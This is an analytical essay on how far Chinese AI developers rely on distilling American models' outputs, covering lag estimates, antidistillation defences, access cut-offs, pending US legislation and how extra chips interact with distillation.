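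Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so *c* might be 1.5 months. Epoch AI supposes that a developer that wants to use a rival's discovery needs a new training run of about three months. Half a month for testing and release brings the total to five:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| −3.5 | The leader's staff start using a new model |
| 0 | The leader releases a model of about the same ability |
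| 1.5 | The trailing developer has collected enough outputs |
| 4.5 | It finishes training |
| 5 | It releases the student |

If the developer repeats this every four months, its lag grows from five months just after each release to nine just before the next, and averages seven. Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023 is also seven months, but the match means little because other reasonable assumptions give anything from three to ten months.

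The top row is there because leading developers have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes, although this may have been an earlier version than the one Anthropic announced on April 7. The public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff. A student that matched Fable 5 within five months of its release would be up to eight and a half months behind Anthropic's internal models, and further behind if Anthropic had improved them out of public view. Providers can lengthen this delay by withholding models for longer.

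A developer can also shorten the cycle by finishing pretraining before the teacher comes out and using the teacher's outputs only for fine-tuning. Collection can start quickly, since MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If collecting outputs takes two weeks, training takes a month and release takes two weeks, the developer's model would come out two months after the teacher.

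Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have been faster still. Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1, the model it equalled, came out on September 1. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, one to two months later. If Moonshot's cycle takes five months, its own work must have made up for three to four of them, and if the cycle takes two months, for up to one. Moonshot could have used Fable 5.1 for some late fine-tuning, but it must have built most of K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 came out.

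### Why a steady lag doesn't prove distillation

If Chinese developers mainly copied the latest American models, their own models would stay a fairly constant number of months behind. They could improve faster only when the American models did, and could never pull ahead. Chinese models have roughly followed this pattern since 2023.

A constant ratio of compute would have the same effect. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, and a trailing developer always has 1/*R* of it. Its lag in months is then

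12 × log *R* / log *G*

If *G* were 10, a developer that stayed at a quarter of the frontier's effective compute would remain about seven months behind, whether or not it had used a rival's model. Distillation could help it reach a quarter, but so could better algorithms.

Developers have also caught up quickly without a teacher model. Knowing that something is possible can save them a lot of time. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team built a program called RoseTTAFold that scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its details, and probably used about half as much compute. Epoch AI has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

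A developer can also achieve a short lag by spending heavily on compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024, according to Raschka, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice GPT-4's.

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert attributes K3 to its developer's skill at scaling up known methods, including data, algorithms and training environments. Distillation could have supplied some of the data.

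*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* looks for when large-scale distillation might have begun. Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American developers' since some time between August and October 2025. That fits the US security agencies' dating of several of the alleged campaigns to late 2025. But the essay says this isn't a good way to date distillation, and lists other explanations: the essay looks only at the most successful Chinese developers, the tests in the index are easy to train for, and it is easier to follow other developers than to lead.

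The lag also varies more than one would expect from the average. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. The WeirdML team found that the general lag of open models had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. If distillation alone determined the lag, both lags should have moved in the same direction, unless the teacher models had become more useful for hacking and less useful for everything else.

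### What it would take to overtake

Epoch AI argues that copying a leader's methods and training on its outputs mainly help a developer catch up. To get ahead, a developer with less compute has to invent something better or get more compute. Epoch AI doubts that trailing developers will out-invent the leaders. Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, came from Google, and reasoning models came from OpenAI. Testing new ideas takes compute, and some inventions help larger models more than smaller ones. Leading companies can also outbid others for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

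A shortage of chips may, however, help a developer find new methods, because it forces the developer to look for savings, and small training runs make it less risky to try unusual ideas. Under these conditions, DeepSeek developed group relative policy optimization and a method of saving memory when a model processes long texts.

Epoch AI also concedes that a developer that follows closely will find it easier to overtake later. How much easier depends on how fast the frontier moves. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, a developer five months behind needs an invention worth about six points to catch up, which is most of the seven-point difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. If distillation cuts the gap to two months, the developer needs an invention worth only about two points.

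Keeping the lead would be harder, because American companies can copy the invention and Chinese developers usually publish their methods. Epoch AI expects leading companies to also get more and more research help from their own best models, including those that nobody else can use.

Chinese models already lead in some fields. K3 came first in a public ranking of models that build web pages, ahead of Fable 5. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to report, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Those benchmarks left out long documents, hacking and serious mathematics, and two thirds of them concerned images or agents. But web design is real work, and a model that merely imitated Claude and GPT would be unlikely to lead them both at it.

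Forecasts of general ability depend on which index is used, as do measurements of the lag. Trend lines fitted to Artificial Analysis's scores in July 2026 projected that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027. Lines fitted to Epoch AI's index never crossed. They projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

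A distilling developer might pass the public frontier sooner if a leader were slow to release its next model. In the five-month example, suppose the student's developer adds two points of its own and the leader's next release comes in month six. The student would then be the best model on the market for a month, although the leader's staff would have been using a better one since before the student came out.

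## What happens when access to the outputs is cut?

A provider can withdraw a model at any time, whereas chips keep working once a developer has them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 soon after its launch.

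A formal cut-off may not stop a determined developer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet it has attributed tens of millions of exchanges with the model to Chinese companies. OpenAI cut off users in China in July 2024, and the US security agencies say DeepSeek's alleged campaign began late that year. How far developers can rely on outputs as a substitute for compute therefore depends on how well providers can enforce their restrictions.

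### Restrictions that honest customers also feel

The leading providers already show summaries instead of full reasoning traces, which makes distillation less effective without preventing it. Customers also lose a way to check the model's work. An engineer who gets a wrong load calculation for a beam can't see which step went wrong. Hiding more would do more harm, because customers sometimes want the reasoning itself. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof, which would be worse training material with steps left out, but also useless to a researcher.

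Providers can also check customers' identities at sign-up, monitor for suspicious patterns and screen prompts with classifiers, according to CNAS. These defences caught the large campaigns, but only after millions of exchanges, and Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. CNAS also reports that one large reseller lists "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, which suggests that bans raise its costs more than they block its access.

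Stricter verification means more paperwork and less privacy for other customers. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Claude and promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of a campaign that runs there, and Amazon couldn't hand over the data without breaking its promise to its other customers. Companies also hesitate to warn each other because they aren't sure what they may share under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about customers.

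If a provider suspects an account but isn't sure enough to ban it, it can give that account worse answers. But if distillers are rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly honest customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, or about 11 honest customers for every distiller. Those customers could appeal a ban, but they may never notice that their answers have been made worse.

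### Outputs that teach less

Another option is to alter the text so that people can still use it but a student learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced the best-known method. The provider doesn't know what the student looks like, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It makes a slightly worse copy of this model by shifting its parameters in the direction that most increases its errors on, say, mathematics problems. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, then training on that token would push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher chooses such tokens more often by drawing from

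*P*′(*v*) ∝ exp[log *P*(*v*)/*T* + *λ*Δ(*v*)]

where *P*(*v*) is the teacher's ordinary probability for token *v* and *T* is the temperature. Δ(*v*) is the worse copy's log-probability minus the original's, divided by the size of the shift, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their Δ values are −2 and +2. With *T* = 1 and *λ* = 0.1, each token ends up with a probability of about 50%. The teacher's text gets slightly worse, and a student that trains on it gets a push in the wrong direction.

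Savani and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student. The teacher could still get 70% of problems right while the student ended up worse than before distillation. When they instead raised the temperature to make the teacher's text more random, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% to harm the student as much. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when the defence reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20%, it reduced the student's by about 40%.

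In Savani and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on all the examples equally. Allouah and colleagues also tried an adaptive student, which gave more weight to the examples that helped it most. They compared antidistillation sampling with a method of their own, Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model:

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
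|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five. The teacher also lost five points, which would have raised the error rate for the provider's customers from 13% to 18%. On MATH, the teacher lost less than a point, but the adaptive student lost only about two, which could be chance. Allouah and colleagues regard these results as a lower limit on what a student could recover, because their student used only a simple form of adaptation.

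The extra generation time would probably matter less for a frontier model. The stand-in had three billion parameters, nearly half as many as the teacher, and a model that small would add little to the computation needed to run a teacher with hundreds of billions.

Readability may be a bigger problem. One of the least useful traces in the experiment began with a sensible sentence about a spaceship's speed and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over. Allouah and colleagues had Claude rate how easily a reader could check the reasoning, and Product-of-Experts did better than antidistillation sampling. The method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead rewrites each trace after the teacher has finished it. This brought students down to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, no better than guessing, while the teacher's accuracy rose. But Allouah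 and colleagues found that rewriting can make the traces much worse for readers.

A developer with enough chips may be able to make up for poorer outputs with its own compute. Javaheri and colleagues found that after further reinforcement learning, students trained on mildly altered outputs did almost as well as students trained on unaltered ones, though the students were very small. Javaheri and colleagues also doubt that a provider would accept even a 10% loss in its model's performance, so the stronger versions of these defences may never reach customers.

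### Keeping the best models in-house

The surest way to stop competitors from training on a model's outputs is not to sell access to the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The reason was misuse rather than distillation, but the pause still keeps followers from training on the new models' outputs. It also keeps Anthropic's honest customers from using those models.

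A pause also widens the gap between the models a leading developer's staff use and the ones it sells. In the earlier example, a student that matched Fable 5 was up to eight and a half months behind Anthropic's internal models. If Anthropic held the model back for six months instead of three and a half, that maximum would rise to 11 months. Meanwhile, the best model on sale might not improve, and a student could catch up with it. Chinese models would then look closer to American ones while falling further behind the models Anthropic's staff use.

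Cutting access only works if the other leading developers do the same, since a follower that can't get Anthropic's newest model can try OpenAI's or Google's.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Delaying training slows the leader's own progress, so it also gives followers time to catch up with its internal models. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is 12% to 23% of such a lead.

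### What Congress might add

The main bill against distillation is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require regular assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on April 22, 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that it would cost about $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

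The bill would also require officials to decide whether to put the companies responsible on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. But as CNAS points out, the department doesn't currently treat answers from an API as something it can control, so listing a company might not stop American providers from serving it. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

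Other proposals would help the providers defend themselves. One bill would let developers share more information about distillation campaigns (Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Another would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidance on distillation attacks (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

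In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that the law should target fraudulent accounts rather than treat a model's answers as property, and that sanctions may be better at punishing distillation than at stopping it. The earlier Just Security article describes the companies' own defences as triage, because a developer that gets caught loses little more than some accounts. Unlike Sokhansanj, it recommends escalating sanctions, but it warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

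### What a cut-off developer could use instead

A developer that really did lose access would have several substitutes, and they differ in how many chips they need:

| Substitute | The most it can teach | Extra chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs already collected | What the old teacher could do | None |
| Open-weight models | What the best open model can do | Some, to run the teacher |
| Other Chinese developers' models | What the best Chinese model can do | Some, or none through an API |
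| Human experts | What experts can solve and write down | Few |
| The developer's own model | Anything that a check can confirm | Many, for hard problems |

Outputs a developer has already collected stay useful, but they go out of date. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the teacher model that generated them will be 14 points behind it after a year.

Open-weight models are a more lasting replacement because nobody can take them back. American developers use them too. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Developers who download the teacher can also see its probabilities, which lets them use on-policy distillation, the method that saved Alibaba a lot of chip time. That alone might make a somewhat weaker teacher worth using.

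But the developer has to run the teacher on its own chips. At the speed at which DeepSeek generated R1's training examples, an open model of R1's size would need about 480,000 chip-hours to write 410 billion tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax probably collected no more than that in the campaigns reported in February. The 480,000 chip-hours equal 17% of the chip time DeepSeek used to train V3, a noticeable but not prohibitive amount.

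Chinese developers could also train on the outputs of Chinese models that were trained on American ones, but this would mainly help the weaker developers. The developer with the best model in China would have no stronger Chinese model to train on, so it would lose the most from a cut-off.

Human experts could help with problems that no available model solves. China's industry for this work may be underdeveloped, but the Zyphra researcher who doubts that distillation matters much thinks it could grow quickly because China has plenty of experts. A developer could also use experts only for problems its own model never solves and generate the other examples itself, which would cost less than the $80 million estimated earlier for replacing all of R1's examples.

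How many chips that takes depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 correct solutions of 5,000 tokens each, and generates text as fast as DeepSeek did for R1:

| Success rate | Attempts | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 500,000 | 2,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 58,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | 5.8 million |

The last figure is twice the chip time used to train V3. These estimates are probably too high, because DeepSeek's speed presumably already allows for rejected attempts, but the pattern holds. On problems that the developer's model sometimes solves, replacing a teacher model takes little extra compute. On the hardest problems, the developer needs many more chips to replace what a small API bill used to cover. If the model never succeeds, extra chips don't help until somebody supplies a way to start.

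### Would the gap widen?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and Chinese companies' access to restricted chips. It doesn't specify how much each measure would contribute. CNAS calls distillation a reliable way for China to follow even faster, so it also expects the gap to grow if distillation stopped.

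The formula for a steady lag gives a rough idea of how much distillation could account for. If distillation multiplies a developer's effective compute by *f*, losing it completely adds

12 × log *f* / log *G*

months to the lag, where *G* is the yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute. With *G* = 10, as in the earlier example, a lag of seven months becomes 10.6 if *f* is 2 and 14.2 if *f* is 4. Reaching 24 months would take an *f* of 26, or about 10 if the frontier's effective compute grew only fivefold a year. Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving fits the lower end of Anthropic's range, so most of a two-year lead would have to come from restricting chips. The formula also ignores every substitute in the table above, and so probably exaggerates the effect of a cut-off.

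The Zyphra researcher expects very little slowdown. Sokhansanj thinks nobody knows yet, and wants CAISI to measure how much distillation contributes before the government imposes stronger restrictions. He notes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet makes some of China's strongest models.

Lambert doubts that a ban would work. In Interconnects, he predicts that Chinese companies would probably continue despite it, while American researchers and small companies might lose the Chinese open models they depend on. He thinks it would take at least six months to build American replacements that people used. In one respect, outputs are also harder to restrict than chips, because anyone who buys an answer can copy it for free, whereas a chip has to be shipped and can be used in only one place at a time.

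A cut-off might help Chinese developers in the long run. Lambert quotes Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, who argues that companies addicted to distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but might push its competitors to learn those techniques. DeepSeek responded similarly to its shortage of chips.

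Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the bill for voluntary guidance, told CyberScoop he believes that China is choosing to stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the cost, and that it could leapfrog American companies once their market falters. If he is right, cutting off access would force Chinese companies to spend the money now. But according to Anthropic's policy paper, executives at leading Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is holding them back. If the executives are right, their companies aren't choosing to stay behind, and a developer that lost access to a leading model's outputs would want chips it already can't get.

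## How does distillation change what extra chips would add?

Advanced chips became harder for Chinese companies to get in November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published an interim rule to stop companies that can't buy such chips from renting them in data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that one worry behind the rule was that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic's policy paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were already training their flagship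 models that way.

American policy had moved in the other direction ten months earlier, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of licence applications for some chips bound for China. Another reversal could give Chinese developers a chip infusion, a large and fairly sudden rise in their supply of advanced chips.

How much extra chips would help a developer that trains on a rival's outputs depends on whether chips and outputs are substitutes or complements. Two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful. For example, a bicycle is less useful to someone who can take the bus. They are complements if having one makes the other more useful, as with a printer and ink.

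### An illustration: three times the chips

The numbers in this example are invented, though a saving factor of 3 fits Epoch AI's weak guess of a severalfold saving. A leading developer has 1 unit of compute and a trailing developer has 0.1. The trailing developer's own methods are as good as the leader's, and distillation gives it a saving factor of 3, so it performs as if it had 0.3 units, which is its effective compute. Then its chips triple, giving it 0.3 units of physical compute, while the leader's compute stays the same.

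A tripling is large but plausible, since it amounts to about a year's normal growth arriving all at once. In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold a year for models from elsewhere.

If the saving factor multiplies all of the developer's compute, effective compute rises to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. This could happen if the teacher helped the developer find a mixture of training data that improved large training runs as much as small ones.

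Distillation might instead only set a minimum for effective compute. Copying gets the developer to 0.3, and its own chips matter only if they could get it further without a teacher. After the tripling, they could get it exactly to 0.3, so the new chips don't raise effective compute yet.

The saving factor might also shrink towards 1 as the student approaches the teacher's level, because the teacher has less left to teach. A simple version is

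*f* = 3^(−log₁₀ *C*)

where *C* is the developer's physical compute as a share of the leader's. The factor is 3 when *C* is 0.1 and 1 when *C* is 1. When *C* is 0.3, it is about 1.8, which makes effective compute 0.53. Other formulas would give other results between 0.3 and 0.9.

Finally, outputs might make reinforcement learning more productive. Suppose the developer at first uses 0.02 units of compute on reinforcement learning and 0.08 on everything else. A good starting point from the teacher makes each unit of reinforcement learning worth 5, and distillation makes each of the other units worth 2.5. Effective compute is again 0.02 × 5 + 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.3. If the developer puts 0.12 of its 0.2 new units into reinforcement learning, effective compute rises to 0.14 × 5 + 0.16 × 2.5 = 1.1. With the old proportions, it would have risen to only 0.9.

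| What distillation does | Effective compute before | After chips triple | Saving factor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no teacher) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Multiplies all compute | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Sets a floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Helps less near the teacher's level | 0.3 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| Makes reinforcement learning more productive | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Benchmark scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the proportional increase in compute matters more than the absolute increase. Without a teacher model, tripling the chips triples effective compute. The same is true if distillation multiplies all compute by a constant factor, so in that case the teacher doesn't change the value of extra chips. If distillation instead sets a floor under effective compute, or multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as chips are added, tripling the chips less than triples effective compute, and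 the teacher's outputs and chips are substitutes. If the outputs make reinforcement learning more productive, tripling the chips more than triples effective compute, and the two are complements.

### Which skills fit which case

The evidence that the factor shrinks is strongest for predicting text. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining eventually catches up with distillation, but does so later for larger students. With three times the chips, a developer would probably train a larger model rather than train the same model for longer. If it scaled parameters and training tokens by the same proportion, each would grow about 1.7-fold. The factor should then shrink more slowly than if the model's size stayed fixed.

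In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, using seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the student trained on the largest dataset scored 6.6 points higher than one trained on a smaller dataset. After both students went through reinforcement learning, the gap was 1.6 points, so the researchers' own compute had made up for about three quarters of the advantage from the additional teacher data.

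The same experiments show that a better start doesn't make further compute useless. Liu and colleagues used a reinforcement learning recipe that the team had earlier applied to a weaker student, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table shows how many percentage points it added to each student's scores:

| Student before reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
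|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 13.5 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Liu and colleagues' stronger model | 10.6 | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

The average gain was 13.1 points for the weaker student and 10.9 for the stronger one. If distillation multiplied all compute, the gains should have been about equal. If it only set a floor, the stronger student should have gained much less. The result is closer to a multiplier, but the evidence is limited because both students had learned from R1 and neither comparison includes a model trained without a teacher.

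The team's earlier paper, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), also reports that reinforcement learning let fine-tuned models solve problems they couldn't solve before. So in mathematics and programming, a developer can use its own chips to improve a model beyond what it copied.

*Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared how training runs on mathematics problems progressed. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning improved the model slowly, because the model had to search for good solutions from scratch. Fine-tuning the model first helped most early in reinforcement learning and less as training went on, which again suggests a shrinking factor. Imitating examples and learning from rewards at the same time, in a fixed proportion, worked worse than reinforcement learning alone.

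A floor is most plausible for things that a student learns only by imitation, such as the format of an answer or the conventions for calling a tool. A student needs few examples of these and gains nothing from further practice. Liu and colleagues found that scores rose during the first five passes through the teacher's solutions and then levelled off, so a developer that spent its new chips on more passes would gain almost nothing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. The model can't have learned much mathematics from them, so it probably learned to write out its reasoning in the right form. A developer needs very few chips to get this benefit, and extra chips would not increase it.

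The best evidence that distillation and extra compute are complements comes from reinforcement learning with weak supervision. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with very few problems, with partly wrong answer keys, or with rewards based on the model's own judgement. In one test with only eight mathematics problems, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B reached almost its highest training reward within 55 steps. By then it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, and further training added nothing. A Qwen model with extra pretraining in mathematics kept improving for 302 steps and gained 29.7 points.

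Llama had memorised the answers, and the reasoning it wrote often didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning, either on full reasoning traces or on final solutions to the same problems. Reinforcement learning gave Llama skills that carried over to new problems in all three situations only if it had first learned from traces. Further pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect but couldn't replace the traces. For this model, then, extra chips for reinforcement learning were of almost no use unless it had first learned from traces.

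A large Chinese developer's model has been trained on far more mathematics than a three-billion-parameter Llama, and the Qwen models did not need the extra traces. Outputs and chips are therefore more likely to be complements for skills that pretraining barely covers and that are hard to check, such as completing a long task in unfamiliar software.

Distillation and extra chips may also complement each other only for a while. In the earlier example, training on a teacher's traces meant that each chip-hour of reinforcement learning produced about ten times as many groups of attempts with at least one success to learn from. But if the developer has enough chips to reach the same success rate by reinforcement learning alone, the traces no longer give it an advantage on those problems.

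Researchers disagree about how well fine-tuning prepares a model for reinforcement learning. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, some found that several ways of combining the two did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Others traced some contrary results to bugs in the training software and found that, with the bugs fixed, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The survey also reports that the student model that scores best after fine-tuning isn't always the best one to train further with reinforcement learning, and that stopping fine-tuning early can give a better starting point. So collecting more outputs doesn't necessarily increase what a developer gains from using its chips for reinforcement learning.

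### Work done on somebody else's chips

A developer that buys training data doesn't have to generate it, so it can use its own chips for something else. Lambert writes in Interconnects that this matters most to organisations that have money for more research compute but can't get it because chips are in short supply. For them, an API is one of the few ways to get more compute. Using an API is also less risky than building a large cluster, because the developer pays only for what it uses.

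This kind of saving may shrink as the developer adds chips, regardless of the teacher's ability, if it can't collect more outputs to match. Suppose the developer has 0.1 units of compute of its own, and the provider's chips do work that would otherwise take it another 0.2. The developer then has 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 units in effect, a saving factor of 3. If its own chips triple but it can't collect more outputs because the provider keeps banning its accounts, it has 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 units in effect, and the factor falls to 1.7. To keep the factor at 3, it would also have to triple the work it gets from the provider.

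By Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a company that trains and runs its own teacher to distil a large student, on a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, should devote roughly a third of its compute to each of pretraining the teacher, running it and training the student. Using a teacher that someone else trained and runs would therefore save the company about two thirds of that compute. However, the calculation assumes that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which API customers don't normally get.

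Buying training data instead of generating it may not free the chips a developer needs most. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that many Chinese teams run their models on Huawei chips and keep their limited supply of Nvidia chips for large training runs. Because generating data means running a model, these teams could do it on Huawei chips. Buying the data would then free Huawei chips but would not ease the shortage of training chips. Extra advanced chips would ease that shortage directly.

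It would also have to come mostly from abroad. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chips in 2024, when China legally imported about a million from Nvidia. They expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade unless export controls eroded or China solved several technical problems in record time.

### Why overtaking takes more chips than the gap suggests

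A developer that performs as if it had 0.3 of the leader's compute seems to need 3.3 times as many chips to match the leader, because 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. This is only true if the saving factor stays at 3 all the way:

| What distillation does | Chips needed to match the leader |
|---|---|
| Multiplies all compute | 3.3 times as many |
| Sets a floor | 10 times |
| Helps less near the teacher's level | 10 times |
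| Provides a fixed 0.2 units of work | 8 times |
| Makes reinforcement learning more productive | 2.8 times |

The last row assumes that the developer keeps putting three fifths of its new chips into reinforcement learning.

The factor is unlikely to stay at 3 near the frontier, because the best teacher available is the leader's own model. That model can solve many problems that a much weaker student can't, but few that an equally capable student can't, so a developer that has caught up has to find new solutions with its own compute. With no better teacher, the factor tends to 1, and the developer needs nearly ten times its original chips rather than 3.3 times.

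The factor may not fall all the way to 1. Busbridge and colleagues found that some students predicted text better than their teachers. As explained earlier, a student can also outscore its teacher on tests, and an equally good model is still useful for cleaning data and grading attempts. If the factor fell only to 1.3, the developer would need 7.7 times as many chips to match the leader.

Chinese developers' saving factor might appear steady for years without any of this showing, because each time a leading company releases a better model, followers get a better teacher and the gap between teacher and student widens again. A factor measured with that gap in place is weak evidence of what the factor would be for a developer that had nearly caught up.

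The leader's compute also keeps growing. If training compute kept rising 4.8-fold a year outside China and 2.9-fold in China, the difference would cancel out a one-time tripling in a little over two years. With another pair of trend lines that Epoch AI fitted to the same data, 4.3-fold and 3.5-fold, it would take about five years. These trends are old and measure the size of training runs rather than total chips, and Epoch AI has more recently guessed that the overall ratio hasn't changed much.

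### The same chips without a teacher

Now suppose that providers cut the developer off completely and it finds no substitute. Its saving factor drops to 1. With its old chips, its effective compute falls from 0.3 to 0.1. With three times as many chips, its effective compute is 0.3, so the extra chips exactly make up for the loss of the teacher.

What the cut-off costs a developer that already has the new chips depends on what distillation was doing for it:

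| What distillation did | New chips, with access | New chips, without access | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied all compute | 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Set a floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| Helped less near the teacher's level | 0.53 | 0.3 | 44% |
| Made reinforcement learning more productive | 1.1 | 0.3 | 73% |

If distillation only guarantees a developer a minimum level of capability, a government that has already allowed chip sales gains nothing by restricting leading models' outputs. But if those outputs make reinforcement learning more productive, restricting them matters most when the developer has plenty of chips.

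A real cut-off would set the developer back less than this. It would keep what its existing models had learned, so only later models would be affected, and it could turn to the substitutes described earlier. If those substitutes preserved a factor of 1.5 that applied to all compute, the developer's effective compute would be 0.15 with the old chips and 0.45 with the new ones, which is more than it had with full access and the old chips.

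### Counting the teacher twice

Forecasters often estimate a Chinese developer's efficiency by comparing its model's scores with the compute it used. That estimate already includes whatever the teacher contributed. In the illustration, an outsider would see a developer with 0.1 units of compute performing as if it had 0.3, and conclude that it was three times as efficient as the leader. Tripling the developer's chips and assuming the same efficiency gives 0.9, which is right only if distillation multiplies all compute. An outsider who then multiplied by another 3 "for distillation" would count the teacher's contribution twice, get 2.7, and predict that the developer would easily pass the leader.

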